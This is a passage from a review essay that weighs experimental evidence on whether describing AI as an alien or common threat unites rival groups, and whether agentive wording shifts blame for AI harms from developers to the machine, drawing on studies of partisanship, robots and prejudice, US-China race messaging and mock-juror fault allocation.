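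The two sets of instructions also produced very different results in the peaceful game, which had no threat, so the fall from 61 percent partly reflects an unusually high starting point. A later experiment avoids this problem by comparing the two descriptions only within the conflict game. Players gave 48 percent of their tokens when the threat was described as one to the group and 38 percent when it was described as one to them personally. Among groups that discussed the game beforehand, those that talked more about defending their side contributed more under a group threat but less under a personal one.

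Weisel and Zultan see the same pattern outside the laboratory. Charitable giving in the United States tends to rise after a mass shooting but falls in the places where the shooting happened. Local companies donate more after small disasters and less after major ones. Weisel and Zultan acknowledge that these are correlations. People whose town has just suffered a disaster may simply have less to give.

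If they are right, a warning that AI threatens humanity should unite people better than a warning that it will take the reader's job. Talk of aliens is the first kind of warning, since aliens would threaten the whole species. So is Coxon's resignation post, which said that two named companies were gambling with "our lives".

In the conflict game, however, players who cooperate are helping their own side to hurt the other. If the two groups were the United States and China, Americans who worked together to build superintelligence before China did would be cooperating in this sense. People who make the alien comparison hope that the two sides will cooperate with each other.

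Research by Felicitas Flade, a social psychologist at the University of Mainz, with Yechiel Klar and Roland Imhoff does look across such divides. Flade described it for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). They showed participants a series of speakers who differed visibly in race or gender, or whose names marked them as Jewish or Arab. The speakers talked about either everyday matters or a common threat, such as terrorism or disease. Participants then had to remember who had said what. Someone who confuses one Arab speaker with another, but never with a Jewish one, has been sorting the speakers by ethnicity.

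When the speakers discussed a common threat, participants made fewer mistakes of this kind. The effect appeared even among Israeli Jews and Arabs, with speakers discussing the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The speakers did not have to like each other or work together, and the threat did not have to affect the participants directly. These results give some support to the hope that a shared danger will blur old divisions. Disease was among the threats, so the danger doesn't seem to have to possess a mind or come from abroad. But remembering who said what doesn't show that people would give anything up for the other side.

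### Republicans, Democrats and foreign enemies

Uniting the two American parties is a harder test for a common threat than uniting strangers in a laboratory, because the parties' members already distrust each other. Many commentators have predicted that a new foreign rival would bring the parties together, as the Soviet Union supposedly did. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) tested this prediction in three ways.

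Her first study used speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017. For each of 30 countries that had provoked a security crisis for the United States, a computer program predicted a speaker's party from the words used about that country. The more accurate the predictions, the more the parties' language differed. Crises had little consistent effect on this difference. Some results suggested that crises had once brought the parties' language closer together, but that pattern depended on a handful of crises before 1940.

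Myrick then compared 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012. The gap between how Republicans and Democrats rated the president narrowed slightly during a crisis. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, the effect had halved and was too small to distinguish from chance. An approaching election affected the gap far more than a foreign crisis did.

Finally, in June 2019, she ran an experiment with 2,500 American adults. Most read a summary of the danger from China, based on real intelligence assessments and attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. A control group read nothing. When the summary was attributed to experts, the gap between Republicans and Democrats in how threatening they found China was about a third of the gap in the control group. When it was attributed to the Trump administration, the gap was twice as large as in the control group, because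 Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not. Neither version made the parties significantly warmer toward each other, even when the text described China as a threat to democracy and human rights.

In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Republicans and Democrats, after preregistering their plan. They added a version that attributed the warning to the Biden administration. This time, members of both parties moved toward tougher policies on China by similar amounts, whoever gave the warning. But partisan hostility did not change on any of the four measures.

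Yeung and Xu think the results differ from those of 2019 because the parties came to agree about China in the four years between the experiments. A Democrat who already believes that China is dangerous has little reason to reject the message just because Trump delivers it. If so, the warning drew on an agreement that political leaders had already reached rather than creating one.

A common enemy can also push the parties further apart. In *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,670 Republicans and Democrats between October 2019 and January 2020. Each participant read one of three news articles, about prehistoric drawings, Fourth of July celebrations, or a joint threat to the United States from Iran, Russia and China. They then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had a college education, with extra pay for accuracy.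 Next, a computer program showed them an estimate about 50 points from their own, which they were told came from someone in the other party, and they could revise their answer.

Republicans who had read about the common enemy moved less toward the supposed Democrat's answer than those who had read about the drawings. The article about the Fourth of July had no such effect. The common-enemy article made no significant difference to Democrats. Republicans felt more American after reading it, but no closer to Democrats. Jahani and colleagues suggest that when hostility is high enough, people see their domestic opponents as friends of the enemy, so a reminder of the enemy makes the opponents look worse.

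Halfway through the fieldwork, in January 2020, American forces killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and many people feared a war. Republicans who took part afterwards were even less open to the supposed Democrat's answer than those who had taken part before. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people were not randomly assigned to take part before or after the killing. The crisis also began with a Republican president's decision, which could itself have divided the parties. And the study measures only whether people will learn from an opponent about immigration, which the parties were already fighting over. The results suggest that a common enemy can backfire, but they are too limited to show how often this happens.

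### When a threat unites rivals

Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us And Them*, help explain why the results vary. In a series of preregistered survey experiments, they described the threat from China vividly to some Americans, and told some of them that policymakers of both parties agreed about it. The vivid description alone had no effect on polarisation, but combined with the news that policymakers agreed, it reduced polarisation significantly. It also made people more willing to break the norms that limit the use of force against China, the kind of drawback that led Sherif to give up on common enemies.

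A threat is most likely to unite rivals when they need each other to deal with it and see it as a danger to all of them. If they distrust each other, they also need to hear about it from a source both sides accept, or from their own leaders in agreement. The threat doesn't have to come from outside. The Robbers Cave boys cooperated over a water tank, and the boys in New York State united against the men who ran their camp.

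For rivals to unite, neither can believe that the other is on the enemy's side, and this condition is also harder for AI to meet. The Republicans in Jahani and colleagues' study seem to have vaguely suspected that Democrats sympathised with Iran. In AI, the suspicion would be well founded, since the United States and China are both building the systems that supposedly threaten them, and so are OpenAI and Anthropic. Telling Americans that advanced AI is an alien force may therefore remind them that China is helping to build it. They would naturally respond with anger at China or an effort to stay ahead of it.

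### Deference or scrutiny

Even when a threat unites a group, the governance of developers depends on how the group then treats its own powerful members. Research on this gives critics of the alien comparison some reason to worry. Weisel and Zultan, summarizing several decades of work, report that when a country is attacked, its people tend to rally behind whoever is in office and support military action. One reason, according to the scholarship Myrick reviews, is that the government knows more about foreign dangers than anyone else, so opponents keep quiet or offer support.

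AI developers similarly know more about AI than legislators and the public do. A frightened country might defer to them too, believing that only they understand what is coming. However, none of these researchers measured trust in companies, and presidents hold public office and represent the nation, unlike software firms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Yeung and Xu's experiment comes closest to showing how an external threat affects attitudes toward domestic companies. One of the policies they asked about was financial support for American companies in strategic industries. After a warning about China, average support for this policy rose among both Republicans and Democrats, whether the warning came from Biden, Trump or the experts. Yeung and Xu did not ask about safety tests or liability, so people who want to subsidise these companies may also want to regulate them.

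Leaders can see these advantages too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, lists unifying the public among the main reasons for emphasising an external threat, and warns that even people who do this in good faith can lose control of the results. Research cited by Weisel and Zultan suggests that democratic leaders are more likely to start a conflict with another state when they face unrest at home. Barclay and Benard's high-ranking players exaggerated rivals more than impersonal dangers. Together, these two findings suggest that the head of an AI company has more to gain from emphasising the threat from a Chinese competitor than from calling the company's own product an alien.

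Sherif's findings suggest that deference can also be useful. While his groups were competing, a leader who made peaceful gestures risked criticism and loss of standing. Once the groups had shared goals, their members supported leaders who cooperated with the other side. If the same holds for nations, an American president would find it easier to sign an AI treaty with China when Americans are inclined to follow. Whether the treaty bound American companies would then depend on the president, who would face little public pressure.

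Deference also fades over time. Support for a war tends to fall as casualties mount, and people respond more to deaths in their own area than to national totals. The parties came together after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but within two years Myrick's measures of partisan division had reached record highs. Americans with personal ties to victims were less likely than others to approve of the president. Bereaved families led the campaign for an independent commission, which Congress created in November 2002 and which examined the government's failings as well as the attackers' plans.

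## Experiments in which robots or AI are the common threat

Robots are a closer stand-in for an alien mind than rival businesses, foreign governments or a broken water supply, because they are plainly not human. The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Kurt Gray and the marketing researcher Noah Castelo compared robot workers to the aliens in the film *Independence Day* in a commentary on the University of Alberta's website, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020). In the film, the people of Earth put aside their differences when aliens attack, and the researchers suggested that robot workers might have a similar effect.

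### Six studies of robots and prejudice

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested this idea in six studies in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* They reasoned that Christians and Muslims seem less different from each other when both are compared with a robot. They use the term "panhumanism" for the resulting sense of closeness to all other humans, whatever their race, religion or country. They report 3,312 participants in total, although the final samples of the six studies add up to 3,022.

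| People | What brought robots to mind | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | Nothing (a survey only) | None | People more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced |
| 323 | An article saying that robots were taking more and more jobs | An article calling robots a fad | People rejected 0.38 groups as neighbours, against 0.59 |
| 599 | Rating a humanoid robot as well as four human groups as in-laws, bosses, politicians, doctors and commanders | Rating the human groups only | Human groups scored about 8 points higher out of 100 |
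| 729 | Sharing out bonuses in an imaginary community of humans and robots | The same community without robots | The gap between white and Black workers fell from $4.67 to $1.29 |
| 583 | Writing a short essay on the growing robot workforce | Writing about an anxious moment or about breakfast | More panhumanism, but no overall change in prejudice |
| 607 | Reading that robots may soon marry people, take jobs and run for office | Reading a neutral text about choosing leaders | More panhumanism; human groups scored about 5 points higher out of 100 |

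Jackson and colleagues pooled the studies and found an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that a typical person who has just thought about robots is less prejudiced than about 60 percent of people who have not.

They measured panhumanism in two ways. The essay writers sorted twelve groups, including immigrants, Muslims, gay people and political extremists, into either the same box as themselves or a separate one. Those who had written about robots put one more group in their own box than the other writers did. In the last study, participants saw six pairs of circles labelled "You" and "Humanity", each with a different amount of overlap, and picked the pair that best described them. Reading about robots led them to pick pairs with more overlap, by about two-thirds of a step on average.

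Several of the results have other possible explanations. In the first study, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer before running their regressions, which by itself tends to produce a negative correlation between anxiety about robots and the other scores. In the experiment with news articles, nobody read a neutral article, so the one calling robots a fad may have raised prejudice. Imagining a robot as a son-in-law may lead people to rate any human higher. Participants did not rate their own group, so we don't know whether its ratings would have risen as much. In the text for the last study, the researchers asked readers to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to suggesting the answer.

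The bonus experiment is harder to explain away, because it presented robots as fellow workers of roughly equal status and included no questions about prejudice. But the gap for Asian workers did not shrink by a statistically significant amount. The bonuses were also hypothetical, and they averaged about $100, so all the gaps were small.

The essay experiment is the weakest support for the theory. It did not detect an effect on prejudice, though Jackson and colleagues suspect that chance or their absorbing sorting task hid one. They also report an indirect effect, because the essay raised panhumanism and people with more panhumanism were less prejudiced. But they did not assign panhumanism at random, and tolerant people may already feel closer to humanity.

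The most useful finding for the alien comparison is that thinking of robots as a different kind of being was enough to produce the effect, and the robots did not have to be threatening. The effect appeared even though people know that robots come from factories. If the results hold, they suggest that calling AI strange could help to unite people, but they give no reason to add that it comes from outside.

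### Evidence that robots divide people

Jackson and colleagues also report contrary evidence. Across 37 countries, those that had automated fastest over the past 42 years had also become more prejudiced, partly, it seems, because unemployment had risen. They suggest that people who lose work to a machine without realising it may blame immigrants. The machine's appearance may also matter. A humanoid robot in a factory resembles a member of another group, whereas a self-service till is just equipment that leaves people competing for fewer jobs.

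The contrast between the robot and the till offers some support for describing AI as an alien mind. Most AI reaches people as software, which is more like the till, and calling it that might make people see it as another kind of being. Jackson and colleagues did not test whether a change of wording has this effect.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Jackson and colleagues' studies. The closest work, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2024), is much more pessimistic. It concludes from eight studies that perceiving robots as a threat makes people less willing to help others. In one experiment, 400 people on the Chinese survey platform Credamo read a news page modelled on Jackson and colleagues' articles. One version said that robots would take human jobs and threaten humans, and the other said that robots were a passing fad. Each participant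 then named someone from a group they belonged to, or from one they did not, and rated how important it was to help that person.

The threatening page lowered the average rating for outsiders from 4.26 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale and did not change the rating for insiders. If the robots had led people to see all humans as one group, the rating for outsiders should have risen.

Xu and colleagues also measured behaviour. They asked 161 people at a university to write about either the threats robots pose or the ways robots help, and then to write an encouraging letter to children in poor, remote areas. People who wrote about threats produced letters about 40 percent shorter, but letter lengths varied so much that the difference was barely statistically significant.

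These results do not flatly contradict those of Jackson and colleagues, because a person can become less prejudiced without becoming more helpful. Xu and colleagues add that their materials stressed the threat, while Jackson and colleagues mostly just reminded people that robots exist. That explanation fits the bonus experiment better than the one with the news articles, since an article about robots taking jobs is also threatening.

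In another experiment, Xu and colleagues measured panhumanism and several kinds of worry. The robot threat made people less helpful, and worry about humanity's future explained more of this effect than worry about losing one's own job did. Panhumanism did not explain it. The evidence for these explanations is only correlational, but it fits badly with the idea, drawn from Weisel and Zultan's work, that a threat to the whole group brings out cooperation.

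Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people who believe jobs or other resources are scarce may look for scapegoats instead of allies. The second is that people don't credit robots with full minds, so they may not see robots as proper opponents and may keep finding opponents among other humans. Under the second explanation, an AI with a convincing mind could unite people better than a robot does.

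Research described in PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* suggests that people who feel threatened by robots come to prefer hierarchies because clear ranks restore a sense of control. The researchers do not think this is inevitable. If AI has the same effect, that would be another reason to expect people to defer to AI companies.

### Three messages about a race with China

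Being kinder to one's neighbours is very different from supporting an agreement with a rival state. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested opinions on such an agreement in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling company YouGov. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe their methods in *Appendix A* of the resulting report, which the research group GovAI published in January 2019.

In the experiment reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and each of the others also read a short news article. The nationalist article quoted a National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The article on the dangers of the race quoted Elon Musk and warned of a catastrophic war. The "one common humanity" article gave the same warning about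 war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people rather than to destroy civilisation.

Participants then gave their views on two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated.

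The article quoting Musk reduced support for military investment, the only change GovAI reports. The appeal to common humanity and the nationalist article had no detectable effect, and no article measurably increased support for cooperation.

GovAI reports that support for military investment fell by 27 percent, but does not say what this is a percentage of. Its *Executive summary* says that the article "slightly decreases" support, so it is unlikely that more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds. *Appendix B* shows that Zhang and Dafoe converted each answer into a number, so the 27 percent may be a fall in the average of these numbers.

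The meaning of such a percentage depends on where the scale's zero lies. If answers run from −2 to 2 and average 0.5, a 27 percent fall is about 0.14 of a point. If the same answers are scored from 1 to 5, the average is 3.5 and a 27 percent fall is almost a full point. The figure could also be a drop of 0.27 of a point misreported as a percentage. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

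An explicit appeal to common humanity, which people who compare AI to an alien threat hope to evoke, did not make Americans in this experiment more willing to give up an advantage. The experiment doesn't show that such appeals work less well than plain warnings about war, because the two articles differed in whom they quoted as well as in their message. It also didn't test anything like an alien threat, since both articles described the danger of humans using AI against each other, not of AI escaping human control.

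### People who fear AI and support military AI

A survey conducted in January 2026 raises the possibility that fear of AI makes people want more of it in their own army. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the responses of 9,000 people, a thousand each in China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom and five European Union countries. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated the risks of AI, including unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence.

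Jungherr and colleagues found that, with other attitudes held constant, each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, although they had predicted less support. The link between perceived benefits and support was much larger, at 0.45. The link between risk and support also appeared for the system that kills without human intervention, the use that gives a machine the most control.

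Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may fear AI but also expect other states to use it, and so conclude that their own army can't do without it. A player in the race models who expects the rival to race reasons the same way. Or people who see great risks in AI may simply consider it a powerful technology. Some participants may also tend to give high ratings to everything. Jungherr and colleagues had also expected confidence in the international order to go with lower support, but it went with higher support by the same amount. Because the survey did not vary what people read, it can't show whether a warning about AI would change anyone's view of military AI.

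### Warnings about losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) addresses the common-threat argument to the superpowers, warning that unless they work together, they risk a future in which "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses". This describes AI as a third competitor that both countries have reason to fear. No large experiment seems to have tested whether such a warning makes people more willing to support an international agreement.

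The study that comes closest is a small pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, in which a researcher recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a frequent topic. About half imagined being the American president and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly and that China would soon put it in charge of its military. In the scenario, the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike.

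All 42 then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next hundred years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates. On average, they put the chance of a robust joint pause in AI development at 19 percent, against 13 percent in the other group, and the chance of mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres at 28 percent, against 23. These were forecasts, so they don't show whether participants wanted such cooperation. Of those who read the scenario, 38 percent, or about eight people, authorised the strike. In the scenario, China was about to hand control to an AI system it had built, so participants could respond to the danger from AI by attacking China.

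### From fellow feeling to a treaty, and from a treaty to rules

Participants gave up nothing by choosing a pair of overlapping circles, but an agreement to limit AI would require Americans to give up an advantage and rely on China to do the same. An American may feel close to people in China and still expect the Chinese government to cheat. Closeness might make voters more willing to let their leaders negotiate inspections, which could change what each side expects of the other, but none of these experiments measured that.

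Even an agreement might not require anything of developers. The cooperation that Zhang and Dafoe described to their participants could mean common safety standards, or only joint work between American and Chinese research labs, which would place no duty on any company. A government can also impose licences or safety tests on its own companies without a foreign partner, so people can support such rules without feeling closer to a rival country. Their main worry may then be that the rival will get ahead, and a message about common humanity does little to ease that worry.

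Broad agreement that AI is dangerous has the same limitation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The wording came from a statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. Voters and developers could both endorse it because it did not say what anyone would have to do.

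A stronger sense of common humanity could even work in developers' favour, because developers are on the human side when people divide the world into humans and machines. Jackson and colleagues' participants sorted twelve groups, but these did not include robot makers or the employers who buy robots, so the results can't show whether thinking about robots also made people feel closer to either group.

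## Experiments on whether wording shifts blame from developers to the machine

A sense of common humanity would do little to help govern developers if the wording that produced it also made people forget who builds AI, as the concealment claim predicts. Nobody seems to have tested this with the alien comparison, but experimenters have varied whether a description of an accident names the person who caused it, and whether a text presents an AI system as a tool or as something that acts by itself. The alien comparison goes further in both respects, because aliens have no maker on Earth to name and they act by themselves.

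### Accidents that someone causes and accidents that happen

The basic finding comes from an experiment about a restaurant fire rather than AI. In *How much for a transitive?* (2010), Fausey and Boroditsky gave 236 Stanford students a short account of the fire. About half read that a diner, Mrs. Smith, "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", and the others read that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". Both accounts describe the same events with the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Students who read the first account, where Mrs. Smith is the subject of the verbs, blamed her more (4.8 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689).

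In another experiment, 179 students also saw how much blame an independent panel had given Mrs. Smith, and decided only what she should pay. The wording still changed the amount by $153. Raising the panel's rating from 1 to 7, on a scale that ended at 8, changed it by about $550.

Fausey and Boroditsky then asked 589 people online about the 2004 Super Bowl show that ended with Janet Jackson's breast exposed on television. Nearly all of them had already heard of it. Participants who read that Justin Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39 percent of the blame, while those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30 percent. The wording had an effect even on people who watched the video. Nearly all the blame taken off Timberlake went to chance, whose share rose from 34 to 43 percent. The wording did not measurably change Jackson's share, or the fines that participants wanted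 for Jackson and for the broadcaster, CBS. So leaving out the person made the event look more like bad luck and did not draw attention to the company in the background.

The records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913 contain a similar pattern. Trials with the wording "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict 77 percent of the time, against 57 percent for those with "it burned". Fausey and Boroditsky point out that this cannot show that words influenced verdicts, because people may have spoken more directly when the defendant was plainly guilty.

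Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant experiments with a large sample of Americans and with Croatian students. The original results were replicated in English. In Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine. The entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, lists no other attempt and records the outcome as mixed. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, later tested Croatian descriptions of other accidents and found the effect on blame for only some of them.

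The effect is therefore real in English but may not hold in every language, which matters because newspapers have also carried the comparison of AI to an alien mind in Russian and Punjabi. On the other hand, "an alien mind is coming" hides AI's developers much more thoroughly than "the candle toppled" hides Mrs. Smith, because the story about the candle still describes her reaching for the napkin.

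### An AI system as a tool or as an agent

When an accident involves AI, people can blame the AI rather than chance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the risks of anthropomorphic language, meaning wording that describes a machine as having human capacities such as thinking, wanting or deciding. One risk it covers is that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

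Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested how such wording affects the people around a system. They were inspired by a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in October 2018 after announcing that it was "not the product of a human mind". But Obvious, a Paris collective, had selected, printed and sold it. The collective had apparently used lightly modified code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and technologist, who received none of the money.

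Participants read about a work made in a similar way. One text described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and another as an artist that acted independently. Participants then rated the responsibility of the AI and of four human parties: the technologist who created the learning algorithm, the artist who trained it, the curator who chose the picture and took it to auction, and the crowd whose images it had learned from. They also divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans.

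Presenting the AI as an agent raised the responsibility attributed to the AI and lowered the artist's, but it also raised the technologist's. Allocations of money shifted in the same way. The curator's and the crowd's shares did not clearly change. These results held whether the work had won acclaim or had broken copyright law.

The artist roughly corresponds to a user and the technologist to a developer, so the agent wording moved responsibility from the user toward the developer, the opposite of what the concealment claim predicts. Perhaps participants reasoned that if the machine did the artist's work, its maker deserved more of the credit or the fine. The technologist's responsibility started low, though, and ranked below that of the artist and the curator with either wording. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two texts differed in what the AI did as well as in how they described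 it.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested a case closer to the harms regulators worry about. They note that some companies have already denied legal responsibility for information their AI produced. In their experiment, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice on curing a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, a recommendation "was generated by" the system, which the company had designed. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients each were, on a scale from 1 to 100.

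Students with little experience of AI held the system more responsible when it was the subject of the verbs. Petersen and Almor also report that this wording made students hold the company less responsible, which would fit the concealment claim, but the evidence for this is fragile. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher with this wording, 72 compared with 69. The reported decrease comes from a regression in which the effect of wording depends on a student's experience with AI, so the main coefficient for wording describes only students at one level of experience, which may not be typical. That coefficient also has the same sign as the one in the model for the AI's responsibility, which Petersen and Almor interpret in the opposite direction. Unless they coded the two models differently, one of the interpretations is backwards.

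With either wording, students assigned the most responsibility to the company, about 70 on average, compared with 49 for the AI and 42 for the patients. Both versions named the company and said that the victims' families were preparing to sue it, so students were unlikely to overlook the company in either case.

### General articles about AI

Most people who hear AI compared to an alien are reading an article or watching an interview about AI in general, not thinking about a particular accident. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of anthropomorphic language in this setting on 815 American adults recruited between January and May 2026.

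Each participant answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The articles were about either language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube). Hou and colleagues edited the articles into two versions with the same substance but different wording. For example, a passage about language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

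The articles on recommendation systems came closer to the relevant contrast, between describing the machine as acting and describing companies as using it. The anthropomorphic version called these systems "smart engines" that make predictions and strongly influence what people buy. The plainer version called them algorithms that "companies use to make predictions" and said that companies use them to influence people.

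To measure how participants assigned responsibility, Hou and colleagues described small and large harms to them. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and the customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. Participants ranked the user, "the developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible, without ties. They judged similar but different cases before and after reading, and Hou and colleagues compared how much the average ranks changed with each wording.

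They reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data would be under one hypothesis than under a rival. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can therefore provide evidence that wording has no meaningful effect, instead of just failing to find one. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence either way.

When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of anthropomorphic wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The 12 included the responsibility of developers or deployers, the responsibility of the AI, and fears of losing control over AI. The evidence also favoured no effect on the responsibility of developers or deployers for each technology separately. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive on the responsibility of the user and of the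 AI, so the wording could still shift responsibility modestly between those two.

Hou and colleagues tested whether a few pages of reading can change people's opinions by giving another group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. This "Doomsday" packet included a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 97 people who read the packet came to see AI's effect on society much less favourably (Bayes factor for a change of about 147,000). They also lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of 37).

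But their ranking of developers or deployers barely moved. The Bayes factor was 3.3 in favour of no change, so the data were about three times as likely if the warning made no difference to developers' responsibility as if it did. This is modest evidence from a small group, and Hou and colleagues had no untreated group for comparison. Still, it suggests that people can become considerably more worried about AI without changing their minds about who is responsible for it. If so, alarm alone neither shifts blame away from developers nor directs it at them. This leaves open whether alarm raises support for regulation.

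Readers of the Doomsday packet also began to use more anthropomorphic language when describing a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.7 and call a factor of 2.9 in the next comparison weak.

None of the excerpts that Hou and colleagues quote describes AI as an alien or as something that is arriving. The matched articles described AI as thinking and deciding, which makes it sound more like a person than calling it an alien mind would. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about one part of the alien comparison, the idea that AI has a mind of its own, but little about the idea that it comes from outside.

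### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Even if wording has little effect, some people blame machines, and the law has to deal with that blame. Under American tort law, which covers compensation for injuries and other civil wrongs, an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear fault or pay anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and studied what they did with blame for a machine when they could not legally assign it to the machine.

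Each mock juror judged two of four cases in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a bad weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

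About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case, and jurors blamed it in a quarter of all their judgments. They blamed it far more often in the two cases where the deployer had also helped cause the harm (37 and 40 percent of the time) than in the two where it had not (10 and 16 percent). One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and put no separate blame on the company, which is what critics of anthropomorphic language fear. Another gave the AI 35 percent in the same case but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

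Three jurors in the manuscript case happened to start from the same division of fault, so comparing them shows how much the next step matters. The sums in the table are based on a loss of $100,000 and a rule that each party pays for its own share.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Deployer pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
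| Juror who gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Juror who scaled everyone up | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Juror who shifted fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user instead of to the deployer. How much leakage they find depends on how much of the AI's share they expect the deployer to absorb. If it should absorb all of it, the juror who scaled everyone up leaked 8 points, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user. By this measure, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 percent). A stricter measure treats scaling everyone up in proportion as neutral, so only the juror who shifted fault to the victim and user leaked anything. By that measure, leakage occurred in 26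 of 95 such judgments (27 percent).

Choosing between the measures is partly a moral question. The 73 percent will matter to people who think a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. The 27 percent better indicates whether jurors changed their view of the humans, since American courts also usually scale up the other parties' shares when one party cannot pay. Most judgments did not blame the AI, so leakage occurred in about 18 percent of all judgments by the looser measure and about 7 percent by the stricter one.

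Some of this may not be leakage from the AI. The juror who ended with 25, 30 and 45 percent moved 25 points to the victim and the user, but only 15 of those had been held by the AI, and the other 10 came from the deployer. This juror had evidently either reconsidered the case or simply given different numbers the second time. Nguyen and colleagues also did not vary how they described the AI, so their experiment shows where blame for a machine can go but not whether describing AI as an alien mind would increase that blame.

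The mock jurors' answers gave little support to the idea that people blame a machine because they see a mind in it. Jurors who thought that the AI systems they used in daily life could plan and control themselves assigned the AI only slightly more fault (a correlation of 0.12), as did those who thought such systems can feel pain or pleasure (0.11). Neither correlation differed reliably from zero, and two-thirds of the jurors gave the lowest possible answer on both pain and pleasure. Most of the jurors who blamed the AI seem to have done so without believing that it can feel anything.

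A legal rule can stop the leakage whatever jurors think. If the law treats an AI system as an employee, the employer takes on the system's entire share of the fault. If the law treats it as a product, the manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defect even if it was not careless, as the European Union requires for AI products released from 9 December 2026. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim harmed by several careless deployers and users collect full compensation from any of them. This would help a victim whose jury had moved fault from the company to a user with no money, but it would not help in the 23 judgments in which fault leaked only to the victim.

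### Blaming the machine along with its developer

The mock jurors' numbers had to add up to 100, so anything they assigned to the AI reduced someone else's share. When experimenters let people blame each party separately, blame for a machine and blame for its developer can rise together.

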